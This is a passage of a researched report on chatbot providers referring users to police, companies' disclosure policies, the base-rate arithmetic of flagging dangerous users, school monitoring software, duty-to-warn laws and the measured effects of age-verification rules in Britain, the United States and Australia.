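Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, have both faced pressure without publishing a more detailed policy. Seven months after the Gavalas lawsuit began, Google still told users in its privacy documents that people may read some Gemini chats and that it may share information to prevent harm. It did not connect the two statements or mention the police. In March, while governments around the world were investigating Grok over sexualised images of children, Reuters found that it had no age checks or text filters. Either company may have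 changed its internal practice without announcing it.

### How many users companies report

OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026, the only such count a major chatbot company has published. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how many involved a named victim. Without an earlier figure, readers cannot tell whether referrals have risen. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of referrals.

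OpenAI publishes the number of requests it receives from governments. The figures are in its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and late 2025, and on its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations or other content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
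| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The police now ask OpenAI for data about 11 times as often as they did in late 2024. They still made only 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter, so by the autumn OpenAI was probably volunteering ChatGPT users' conversations to the police more often than the police were demanding them with warrants. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts.

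In March 2026, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and within weeks he was describing plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. He was also harassing her directly. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other felonies and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites USA Today. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, after OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt.

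In the Florida case, the file contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains of the same omission. Leaving out the replies limits what the company discloses, but it also removes evidence of whether the chatbot encouraged the user. This somewhat supports Tim Marple's suspicion that companies are reluctant to hand over their own chatbots' replies.

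OpenAI sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children 947 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that one user or one image can produce several reports, so the totals don't show how many people offended. The heavier fines that Congress introduced in 2024 can hardly explain an 80-fold rise in a year. More people were using ChatGPT and uploading pictures to it, and OpenAI may also have improved its detection. On 16 November 2026 the company released a new detection tool and announced support for police investigators, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

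### The Australian deadline

Australia offers a better test of a law's effect because its codes for chatbots took effect on a fixed date, 9 March 2026. A week before, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products (*Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*, 2026). Its reporters asked each product for restricted content, read its terms and published statements, and contacted the companies.

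| Steps taken or announced | Products |
|---|---|
| Age assurance | 9 |
| Filters for all users, or blocking Australia | 11 |
| No apparent steps | 30 |

Three-quarters of the companion chatbots reviewed had no working or planned filter or age check. The review may understate compliance, since companies could have been preparing without saying so. Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi told Reuters that they planned to comply but did not explain how. eSafety responded to the findings by warning that it might act against the app stores and search engines through which people reach these services.

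Of the 20 products that had responded, more than half had chosen a route that requires no information about anybody's age. When a law lets companies choose between checking users and changing the product, many will apparently change the product, at least if they don't depend on selling sexual conversation to adults.

One company in the review, HammerAI, said it would initially block Australians. Chub AI withdrew from the country after receiving one of eSafety's October 2025 notices, which only asked for information. The company had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and leaving may have been cheaper than answering more questions. eSafety counted the withdrawal as a positive development, although a service that has left Australia no longer checks users' ages or scans their conversations there.

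Chub AI was one of four companion services in eSafety's report, along with Character.AI, Nomi and Chai. None had meaningful age checks when the notices arrived, and all relied mainly on users' own declarations or app store ratings. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users who wrote about self-harm to crisis support. Chub AI and Nomi did not check the inputs and outputs of all their AI models for illegal or harmful material, and Chai did not check all outputs. Chai and Nomi did not report child abuse material to the authorities or to child protection organisations.

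OpenAI and other large providers monitored their users before they had any duty to, but some of the services with the most intimate conversations hardly monitored theirs at all. A legal duty would change much more at these companies than at OpenAI.

After the notices, Chai replaced free access with a subscription. Payment keeps out many children without requiring a face scan or a passport, but it also ties intimate conversations to a billing record. Nomi promised further age assurance. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s.

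Character.AI was under pressure from more than Australia when it decided to end open-ended chat for minors. The company announced the decision at the end of October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, in the same month as the Australian notices, and the day after two American senators introduced the GUARD Act. Any one of these might have been enough to prompt the decision. A purely commercial explanation is unlikely, because the company was giving up some of its most devoted customers.

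### What six companies tell their users

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues asked when a company is justified in reporting a private conversation to the police, and whether the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI meet those conditions. All six companies are American, and American law permits emergency disclosures without requiring them, so the researchers treat differences between the policies as the companies' own choices.

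The researchers first examined when someone may pass on information from confidential counselling, online posts and private messages. They then compared three sets of American rules: the federal medical privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They generally labelled a condition "required" if it appears in all three. They labelled it "presumptive" if it appears in only some, meaning that a company may depart from it only under narrow exceptions announced in advance. They also added conditions of their own, such as review by a person, and marked some criteria as "recommended".

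| Criterion | Strength | What the policies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| Identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | No company required it |
| A person decides, on facts in the conversation, and the company publishes the deciding factors | Required | Only OpenAI said that people decide; no company published the factors |
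| Suitable recipient, with self-harm cases kept from the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI |
| Only the necessary information passed on | Required | Only Microsoft mentioned a limit |
| Separate control over using the text to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not judged, since companies do not control it |
| Users told the rules in advance, and told of a referral afterwards | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI published both criteria and procedure; no company promised to tell users afterwards |

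Three of the study's authors independently judged each company's documents on the first six criteria and on each half of the last one, making 48 judgements. They were unanimous on 40. They then decided which document should prevail when a company's policies conflict, and redid the seven affected judgements. In the final version they were unanimous on 41, and a majority decided the rest. Their agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently, though other people might choose different criteria.

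The findings depend heavily on which document takes priority when a company's documents conflict. OpenAI's April notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy, updated in September, still allows it to share conversations to protect its property or when it decides that someone has broken its terms. The researchers gave priority to the more specific notice. If the privacy policy prevails, no company confines its referrals to threats to life or physical safety. Microsoft's limit on referrals is also doubtful, because it comes from a company-wide page that may not cover its Copilot chatbot.

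The researchers' credit to OpenAI for not referring self-harm cases to the police also needs qualifying, because it relies on the August 2025 post. Their 27 documents do not include Altman's September 2025 post, in which he said the company would contact "the authorities" about a suicidal minor if it could not reach the parents. He may have meant an ambulance service, but in many places the police answer such calls.

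OpenAI has the most detailed policy and has also faced the most lawsuits and the most direct government pressure over violence, so pressure may have made it more open. However, the study covers a single month and cannot show what the policies looked like before or whether staff follow them.

Cheon and colleagues would allow a company to report a user who has named no target or date if the conversation shows concrete preparation, such as buying a gun for an attack, and a human reviewer confirms the threat is realistic. They also propose that a court review the case before prosecutors punish a user for the conversation itself. This review would have applied to the woman in Florida, whose charge rests on what she typed.

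China has removed much of this discretion. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI in China, such as Baidu, have had to stop generating illegal content when they detect it and promptly inform the authorities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The same applies when they detect misuse of the model. Like the European rule, this duty begins when the company detects a problem, but Chinese law treats some political speech as illegal, so companies can end up reporting people to the police for it.

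### What Canada has done since

Canada's government has put more direct pressure on a chatbot company to report its users than any other democratic government in this record. On 5 March 2026, a week after OpenAI's letter, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, told Altman that he wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The request covered people whom OpenAI's reviewers had already decided not to report. No statute required OpenAI to comply, but a minister had just threatened it with legislation, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

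The government also reconvened an expert panel on online harms that had advised the previous prime minister, according to The Logic. But Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, contains no duty to tell the police. Parliament has not passed the bill, so OpenAI's commitments to Canada remain voluntary. Also in June, researchers at McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against the bill's categories of harm, using long conversations designed to defeat their safeguards. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) describes this as the first systematic audit of its kind.

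### Which changes pressure caused

Every company has faced some legal pressure, so none can serve as a comparison. The judgements in the last column of this table are therefore estimates, based on timing and on whether the company had some other reason to act.

| Change | What came before it | Likely without legal pressure or bad publicity? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal alerts about dangerous users | The Las Vegas explosion | Yes |
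| OpenAI's disclosure of scanning | A suicide, a lawsuit and press coverage | Yes, but later |
| ChatGPT's age prediction | A lawsuit and a federal inquiry | Yes, but more slowly |
| OpenAI's alerts to parents | A lawsuit and a federal inquiry | Perhaps |
| OpenAI's looser referral criteria | A lawsuit and press coverage | Unclear |
| OpenAI's contact point for Canadian police | Tumbler Ridge and a threat of legislation | No |
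| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors | Lawsuits, Australian notices and a US bill | Unlikely |
| Age checks on small companion apps in Australia | A code with a deadline and fines | Unlikely |
| Anthropic's referral in San Francisco | A threat to its chief executive | Yes |
| Anthropic's referral in Florida | Tumbler Ridge and the lawsuits against OpenAI | Unclear |

OpenAI's age prediction looks like a response to the Raine lawsuit, but the company also had a commercial reason for it. In the announcement, Altman wrote that the company wanted to "treat our adult users like adults", for example by allowing flirtatious conversation on request. OpenAI can sell that only if it can tell which customers are adults. Lawsuits probably affected the timing and the decision to treat users of uncertain age as children.

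Some laws have mostly required what large companies already did. By August 2025 OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to a hotline, months before California's first companion chatbot law required it. The same rule would have been new to Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. Bad publicity seems to have influenced OpenAI more than any statute has. Journalists seldom write about the small companion services, which began to act when a regulator contacted them or a deadline approached.

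Commercial motives also affect how much companies keep. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 so that it could train its models on consumers' conversations with Claude, a change no safety law required. Business customers, by contrast, want to keep their documents and research private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes Private Safety Processing, a system the company is developing to run safety checks while customers keep control of their information. Ordinary ChatGPT users have no comparable bargaining power, and lawsuits and governments have mostly pressed OpenAI to monitor their conversations more closely.

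## Whether monitoring finds the people who go on to do harm

OpenAI says that its referrals to the police, more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that the company supported this claim with links to two news reports. Two cases are too few to show how often the company is right, and chatbot providers publish almost nothing about their error rates. But arithmetic and older systems that search for dangerous people give some idea of what to expect.

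### Why most flagged users are harmless

The base rate is how common the thing searched for is in the population searched. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot in a week, about as many as used ChatGPT in late 2025, and one in a million of them, or 800 people, are planning serious violence. Suppose also that the company's software flags 90% of those 800 (its hit rate) and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless users (its false positive rate). All of these figures except the number of users are assumptions.

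The software flags 720 of the 800 dangerous people. It also flags about 800,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged person in 1,100 is dangerous, even though the software classifies 99.9% of users correctly.

Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they recognise 80% of the dangerous people flagged and wrongly refer one in every 100 harmless ones, they refer 576 dangerous people and about 8,000 harmless ones to the police. About one referral in 15 is correct. Together, the software and the reviewers miss 224 dangerous people.

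In general, if b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged people who are dangerous is

h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on b × h/f. The table keeps the error rates the same and changes only the number of dangerous people.

| Users planning violence | Flagged by software | Referred after review | Dangerous people among those referred | Dangerous people missed |
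|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 800,000 | 8,100 | 58 (0.7%) | 22 |
| 800 | 801,000 | 8,600 | 576 (7%) | 224 |
| 8,000 | 807,000 | 13,800 | 5,760 (42%) | 2,240 |

If stricter software wrongly flagged only one harmless user in 10,000 and caught 60% of the 800, about a third of the referrals would be correct, but the company would miss more than half of the dangerous people.

The assumption about reviewers is probably generous. The harmless people whom software flags are those who sound dangerous, such as thriller writers and people raging about a former partner, so they are harder for reviewers to clear than ordinary users.

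OpenAI must be filtering much more strictly than the company in this example, which refers over 40 times as many people in one week as OpenAI did in three months. According to OpenAI's April notice, after the first review staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth and assess them against structured criteria. This should make its referrals more accurate, but nobody outside the company knows how many dangerous people it misses.

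### Searching for suicidal users

Suicidal users are far more common than violent ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the same error rates, the software in the first example would correctly flag about 1.1 million of them and wrongly flag about 800,000 others. More than half of its flags would be correct, compared with one in 1,100 for violence.

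Mistakes in identifying suicidal users also matter less if the chatbot responds only by showing a crisis line. The laws that require chatbots to detect these users and offer them help are therefore much easier to comply with than a duty to report future killers.

OpenAI's estimate is uncertain, and the company warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Software that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce that figure even if nobody were ill. The estimates also describe what people write, not what they go on to do.

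Social media companies have also tried to find suicidal users. In 2017 Facebook began using software to look for suicidal posts, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote a year later that it had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people. Some of those people may have been in no danger, and there was no comparison group to show whether fewer people died. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 article by the legal scholar Mason Marks, who warned that such systems can lead to confrontations with the police and unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation.

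### How much a conversation reveals

Language models can process a whole conversation, so they should distinguish a threat from a short story better than a list of forbidden words can. OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, give some evidence of progress. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders rated 91% of the model's replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. On conversations involving psychosis and other mental health emergencies, the figure rose from 27% to 92%.

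OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. The tests also measured whether the chatbot replied well, which is easier to judge than whether the user will act. Even so, the clinicians OpenAI asked to grade replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Newer models probably recognise distress better, but no model can detect a decision the user has not yet made.

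Clinicians find violence hard to predict even when they meet the person. In a 1993 study at a psychiatric emergency department, the sociologist Charles Lidz and colleagues followed 357 patients who clinicians thought might become violent and 357 similar patients who had not caused concern. Over six months, 53% of the first group and 36% of the second were violent. The clinicians' predictions were better than chance for men but not for women.

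Structured questionnaires do somewhat better. In 2012 the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of such tools covering nearly 25,000 people, many of them offenders or psychiatric patients. Of those rated a moderate or high risk for violence, 41% went on to commit a violent offence. Violence was common in these groups, so the same ratings would be right far less often among ordinary chatbot users.

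In the first example, being flagged by both the software and the reviewers multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by 72,000. In Lidz's study, a clinician's concern multiplied the odds by about 1.4. The comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because their patients had already reached an emergency department. Most chatbot users never mention violence, and software can easily achieve much of the 72,000 by ruling them out. It is harder to judge which of the remaining users are dangerous. The provider then faces much the same problem as the clinicians, but without having met the person.

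Some dangerous users also reveal very little. Five days before the Las Vegas explosion, the soldier asked ChatGPT how much of the explosive Tannerite he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off, according to The Star. He also asked where to buy supplies along his route and which phones could be activated without personal information. Some hobbyists buy Tannerite for target practice, and many people want an anonymous phone. OpenAI found the conversation only after the police named him. Software might now flag this combination of questions, but it would also flag other people who ask similar ones.

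### School monitoring software

American schools have for years monitored what children write. Thousands of school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which check school accounts and devices for signs that students might hurt themselves or others. Companies rarely publish false alarm rates, but some districts keep their own records.

Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported for the Associated Press on records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

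Gaggle was still an improvement on the district's older keyword filter. An official told the Lawrence Journal-World that the older filter had produced 546,572 detections for review since Gaggle launched there, most of them false because the filter could not consider context.

| District | Alerts | What is known about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 incidents in ten months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
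| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year | No count of false alarms |

The Vancouver figure comes from Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, which reproduces an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times. It amounts to about 10% of the district's students. Polk County has more than 100,000 students and received about 125 alerts a year, or roughly one for every 800 students. Differences in how troubled the children are surely can't explain all of this 80-fold gap. Polk's figure may include only the alerts that reached its school safety programme, but the gap suggests that the number of alerts depends heavily on the software's settings and on how schools count them.

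About one in seven of Polk's alerts led to an involuntary hospitalisation under a Florida law for people who pose a risk to themselves or others. The rate alone doesn't show whether the alerts found many children in serious danger or officials hospitalised children too readily. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic.

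Some alerts have also led to arrests. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she wrote in a school chat, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and did not let them speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so school staff had little room to treat the message as a stupid joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment".

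In Florida, Snapchat's software detected a girl's joke about school shootings in a private story, and the company told the FBI. Police arrested her at school within hours. A family in danger would want a provider to act quickly, but acting quickly leaves less time to find out whether somebody was joking.

Lawrence school officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those were as serious as the officials believe, many parents would accept a lot of false alarms about homework. But the officials who bought the software also judged how serious the threats were, and they did not compare their schools with similar ones that lacked it. The records also don't show how many dangerous students the software missed.

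Some alerts came too late to help. One student told The Lawrence Times that an administrator handed her a flagged paper on her last day of school, four years after she wrote it (*Lawrence school board's spyware renewal leaves student journalists' concerns unresolved*).

The Lawrence school district stopped using Gaggle in 2025, but that may not mean Gaggle had failed. According to Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the superintendent said the district had switched to a cheaper product that would save about $35,000 in a year.

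A chatbot provider would probably have a lower success rate than these schools. Distress is common among teenagers, and schools count an alert as useful if it leads to a worthwhile talk with a counsellor. School staff also know the student and can ask what the message meant. A reviewer at OpenAI or Anthropic may have months of conversation to read, more text than a school usually sees, but cannot talk to the user in person.

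### Too many reports for the police

The American system for reporting child sexual abuse material shows the problems that large-scale reporting by companies can cause. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 Stanford University study by Shelby Grossman and colleagues that documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police. Grossman's team interviewed people at technology companies, the National Center and police forces. Officers said they struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. A report that leads to somebody who shared an image once can look much the same as one that leads to somebody who is abusing a child. Companies often left out information that would have helped officers choose.

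Reporting abuse images should be easier than reporting threats, because an abuse image is usually evidence of a crime in itself. An officer who receives a threatening conversation has to judge what someone will do, perhaps without a named victim or a correct address.

Chatbot providers are not currently flooding the police with reports of threats. OpenAI's rate of reporting to the National Center in the first half of 2026 was about 300 times its rate of reporting violent users to police in the third quarter. But a provider that performed like the company in the first example would make about 450,000 referrals a year, more than nine in ten of them mistaken. The overload argument, that police could miss a good report among so many bad ones, is therefore weak against the current voluntary system and strong against a law that penalises companies for failing to report but not for false alarms.

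### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

Therapists have had a duty to warn or protect since the 1970s, so researchers can look for its effect on violence. After the California decision in *Tarasoff*, other states adopted different rules at different times. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate the laws' effect on homicide rates. His fixed-effects model compared each state with itself over time, so that a state's lasting characteristics, such as a long history of violence, would not distort the result. He found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%.

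Edwards reported that the result survived changes to the model and falsification tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. He suggested that patients who know a therapist may report them could avoid treatment that would have prevented violence. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010) quoted an early draft of his paper, which also suggested that the laws give clinicians a reason to avoid the most dangerous patients. If the 9% in the title was the draft's estimate, the result changed considerably before publication, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

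States did not adopt these laws at random. A legislature may act because violence is rising or after a notorious killing, and the homicide rate might have risen even without the law. Homicide in the United States also rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, at different times in different places, partly because of the trade in crack cocaine. A fixed-effects model controls for constant differences between states, but its estimate of a law's effect can include the effect of a local crime wave that happened at about the same time.

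The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The researcher Jeffrey Swanson has estimated that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4% of violence in the United States. For the laws to raise all homicides by 5%, they would have had to deter many potential killers from treatment, including many who had no serious mental illness. This is possible, since therapists also treat people for anger, addiction and failing marriages, but a great many patients would have to know the law and change their behaviour because of it.

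*Tarasoff*-related lawsuits have been uncommon. Soulier, Maislen and Beck (2010), in *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, found 70 cases in a legal database from 1985 to 2006. That is about three a year nationwide, though it leaves out claims that were settled or never reached a reported decision. Clinicians may have feared the law more than the number of cases justified.

Edwards's study gives reason to doubt that a duty to warn necessarily saves lives, but it is a poor guide to how a chatbot law would affect the number of deaths. Therapy can reduce violence, whereas nobody has shown that talking to a chatbot does. A user who stopped confiding in ChatGPT for fear of the police would lose less than a patient who left treatment, although the provider would also lose its chance to notice the danger.

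### Cases in which a report may have prevented harm

The strongest documented case is the former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend in a gym's car park, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also said he had bought several guns. A deputy who read the messages thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning, and IT之家 reports that by May he was also threatening her family.

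Officers went to check that the woman was safe. She had been afraid to break up with him in person and had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent from phone numbers generated by various apps. These gave the police evidence that did not depend on the chatbot, and they arrested him in May. The referral very probably helped end a campaign of stalking.

Whether it prevented a murder is less certain. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates his statement that he would kill her "by the end of this month" to March. If so, the deadline had passed before the sheriff's office received the messages in May. He may have been bluffing or working up to killing her. Prosecutors had charged him with crimes that carry up to 25 years in prison, but accepted a plea deal without prison.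 The sentence included two years of electronic monitoring.

OpenAI's other example is the Brazilian farmer. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) reports that he was accused of planning to kill his son to avoid paying child support. A court released him in August with an electronic tag and banned him from approaching the boy. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. But he denies the accusation, and the case rests heavily on his messages to ChatGPT.

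OpenAI picked both of these cases, and a company has no reason to publicise a referral that wasted police time. But the benefits are also easy to underestimate, because a referral that prevents an attack usually leaves no visible evidence that it worked. OpenAI could provide better evidence by asking police forces what they found after each referral and publishing the totals, including how often they found no danger.

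### When the police already know the person

A referral is most useful when the police have never heard of the person, but they know some of the people who go on to kill. In Tumbler Ridge they already knew about the shooter and the guns in her home, but they could have learned from a report that she was now talking about gun violence. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize someone's guns if there are reasonable grounds to think it unsafe for that person to have them, and recent conversations could support the request. Officers can also warn a school or a relative, or ask a mental health team to visit.

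The campus police in the *Tarasoff* case received the kind of warning that many people wish OpenAI had given in 2025, but they still had to guess what the patient would do.

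## Whether age checks and safety duties have made children safer

Children are easier to identify among a service's users than future killers, because children are common and age does not depend on future decisions. But correctly identifying a child does not necessarily make the child safer. Regulators have fairly good figures on how many children reach some services and have asked children what they see there, but hardly anyone has measured whether children suffer less harm. Most of the evidence concerns pornography sites and social media, because the rules for chatbots are newer.

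### Pornography sites in Britain

Pornography sites provide the simplest test, since the British rule for them has one aim, to keep under-18s out. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) mainly covers the six months after the children's duties began in July 2025. Ofcom demanded data from 32 pornography, social media and dating services, which completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026 all ten of the most popular pornography sites in Britain checked ages, and so did 64 of the top 100. Another ten blocked British visitors, and 26 did neither.

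Ofcom used software to track the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. About 8% of them opened a pornography site, the same share as in an earlier round in May 2025. But Ofcom counted any page that stayed open for at least a second, including pages that only asked for proof of age. Half of the children who opened a pornography site reached only sites with age checks, and the other half opened at least one site without them. The share of children who could have seen pornography this way has therefore probably fallen, perhaps by as much as half. This estimate is rough because only about 28 children opened a site without age checks.

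Some children looked for other sites. Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds, and their visits to Pornhub, which introduced age checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8. Four of the five opened more sites in the second round than in the first. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first round and 25 different sites in the second. Nearly nine in ten of all visits in the second round lasted less than 30 seconds, and Ofcom thinks many children were moving quickly from site to site looking for one without a check.

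Search engines made this easier. When Ofcom typed general pornographic terms into Google without logging in, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. In a separate test of Bing, the figure was 54%. Both companies have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

Estimates of web traffic also suggest that age checks have pushed some people towards sites without them. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. In a smaller group of 58 sites, visits fell sharply at those with checks and stayed broadly stable at those without. Of the 17 unchecked sites in that group, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. These figures combine adults with children and miss many people who hide their location, so they cannot show how many children stopped visiting adult sites.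 A British and Irish association for law and technology teaching warned Ofcom that people who move to unchecked sites may find pirated or illegal material there, which could leave children who move worse off than before.

Since January 2026 the number of top-100 sites with age checks has been falling, because sites without them have become more popular and entered the list. Ofcom has tried to stop this by investigating the companies behind 88 adult services, almost three-quarters of which then introduced checks or blocked British users. By July Ofcom had fined seven companies between £50,000 and £1.35 million. In September Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, was doing enough to keep children away from pornography. If Ofcom finds that it was not, some of the apparent progress on the largest sites will be less certain.

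### VPNs and borrowed identities

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites detect the server's location instead of the user's. A British teenager can use one to appear to be in a country with no age checks. People also use VPNs for work and to protect their privacy.

About 2.2 million people in Britain used a VPN app each day in spring 2026, up from 1.2 million before the duties began. Nobody knows how many of the extra million were children. In a March 2026 survey of 2,167 children aged 11 to 17, a quarter said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% said they did so to reach content or features meant for older people. Another 11% had used one but gave no reason. Ofcom accepts that children may not want to admit to getting round the rules, so the 5% is probably an underestimate.

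Ofcom's tracking study could not settle the question either. According to Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report*, turning on a personal VPN on an Apple device switches off the tracking software. About 55% of the children's smartphones were iPhones. The study also couldn't track games consoles, Chromebooks or Amazon tablets. It may therefore have missed the children most determined to avoid the checks.

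Many ways round an age check need no technology, such as using an older sibling's account or asking a parent to take a selfie. In another of Ofcom's surveys, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round the stronger kinds of check, and 5% said they had done it in the past year. Dating apps seem to have had particular trouble keeping teenagers out. In December 2025 about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds in an audience panel spent time on dating services that had age checks. That is only about 13 of roughly 128 teenagers, but it is still a poor result for services meant for adults. Ofcom says these services have since been tightening their checks.

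### American states with and without age checks

Britain introduced its checks everywhere at almost the same time, so there is no similar part of the country to compare. American states passed their age verification laws for pornography sites at different times, and David Lang and colleagues (2025) used those differences in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* Ofcom cites the study through a submission from the law teachers' association.

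The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each state with a law, they built an artificial comparison state out of a weighted mixture of states without one. They chose the weights so that the mixture's search habits matched the real state's as closely as possible before the law. If the match is good, the mixture should show roughly what would have happened without the law. The estimated effect in any later week is

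searches in the state − (w₁ × searches in comparison state 1 + w₂ × searches in comparison state 2 + …)

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Suppose that searches for a site score 100 in both the real state and the mixture before the law. If they then fall to 50 in the real state and stay at 100 in the mixture, the estimate is a fall of half. The results can depend on choices such as which states to include, so the researchers repeated the analysis with many reasonable combinations. They also published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most striking result afterwards.

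Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied with the laws, fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. These percentages have different baselines, so they do not show that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to the non-compliant site. In most of these states Pornhub complied by blocking all visitors instead of checking their ages, so the study partly measures the effect of losing access to a popular site. People who use a VPN may also appear to be searching from another state, which would exaggerate the fall in Pornhub searches.

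The most important limit is that the search data do not record age. Adults who refuse to upload a driving licence could produce the whole pattern, even if the laws stopped every child. Two American studies from 2026 used site visits instead of searches, and according to Ofcom they also found that people moved from sites with checks to sites without them. Displacement is therefore fairly certain, but it is unclear how much of it involves children.

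### Accounts under the Australian ban

Australia measures its under-16 rule partly by how many accounts platforms close. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they believed belonged to under-16s. Australia has only about 2.6 million people aged 8 to 15. Many children must therefore have had several accounts, and some accounts may have been dormant or wrongly identified. Platforms acted on a large scale, but the total does not measure how many children left.

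An eSafety survey of parents in early 2026 was less encouraging. Most of those whose children had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban said their children still had an account. Some children may have kept accounts that the platforms never identified, and others may have opened new ones with a false birth date. Parents don't always know what accounts their children have, so the true share could be higher.

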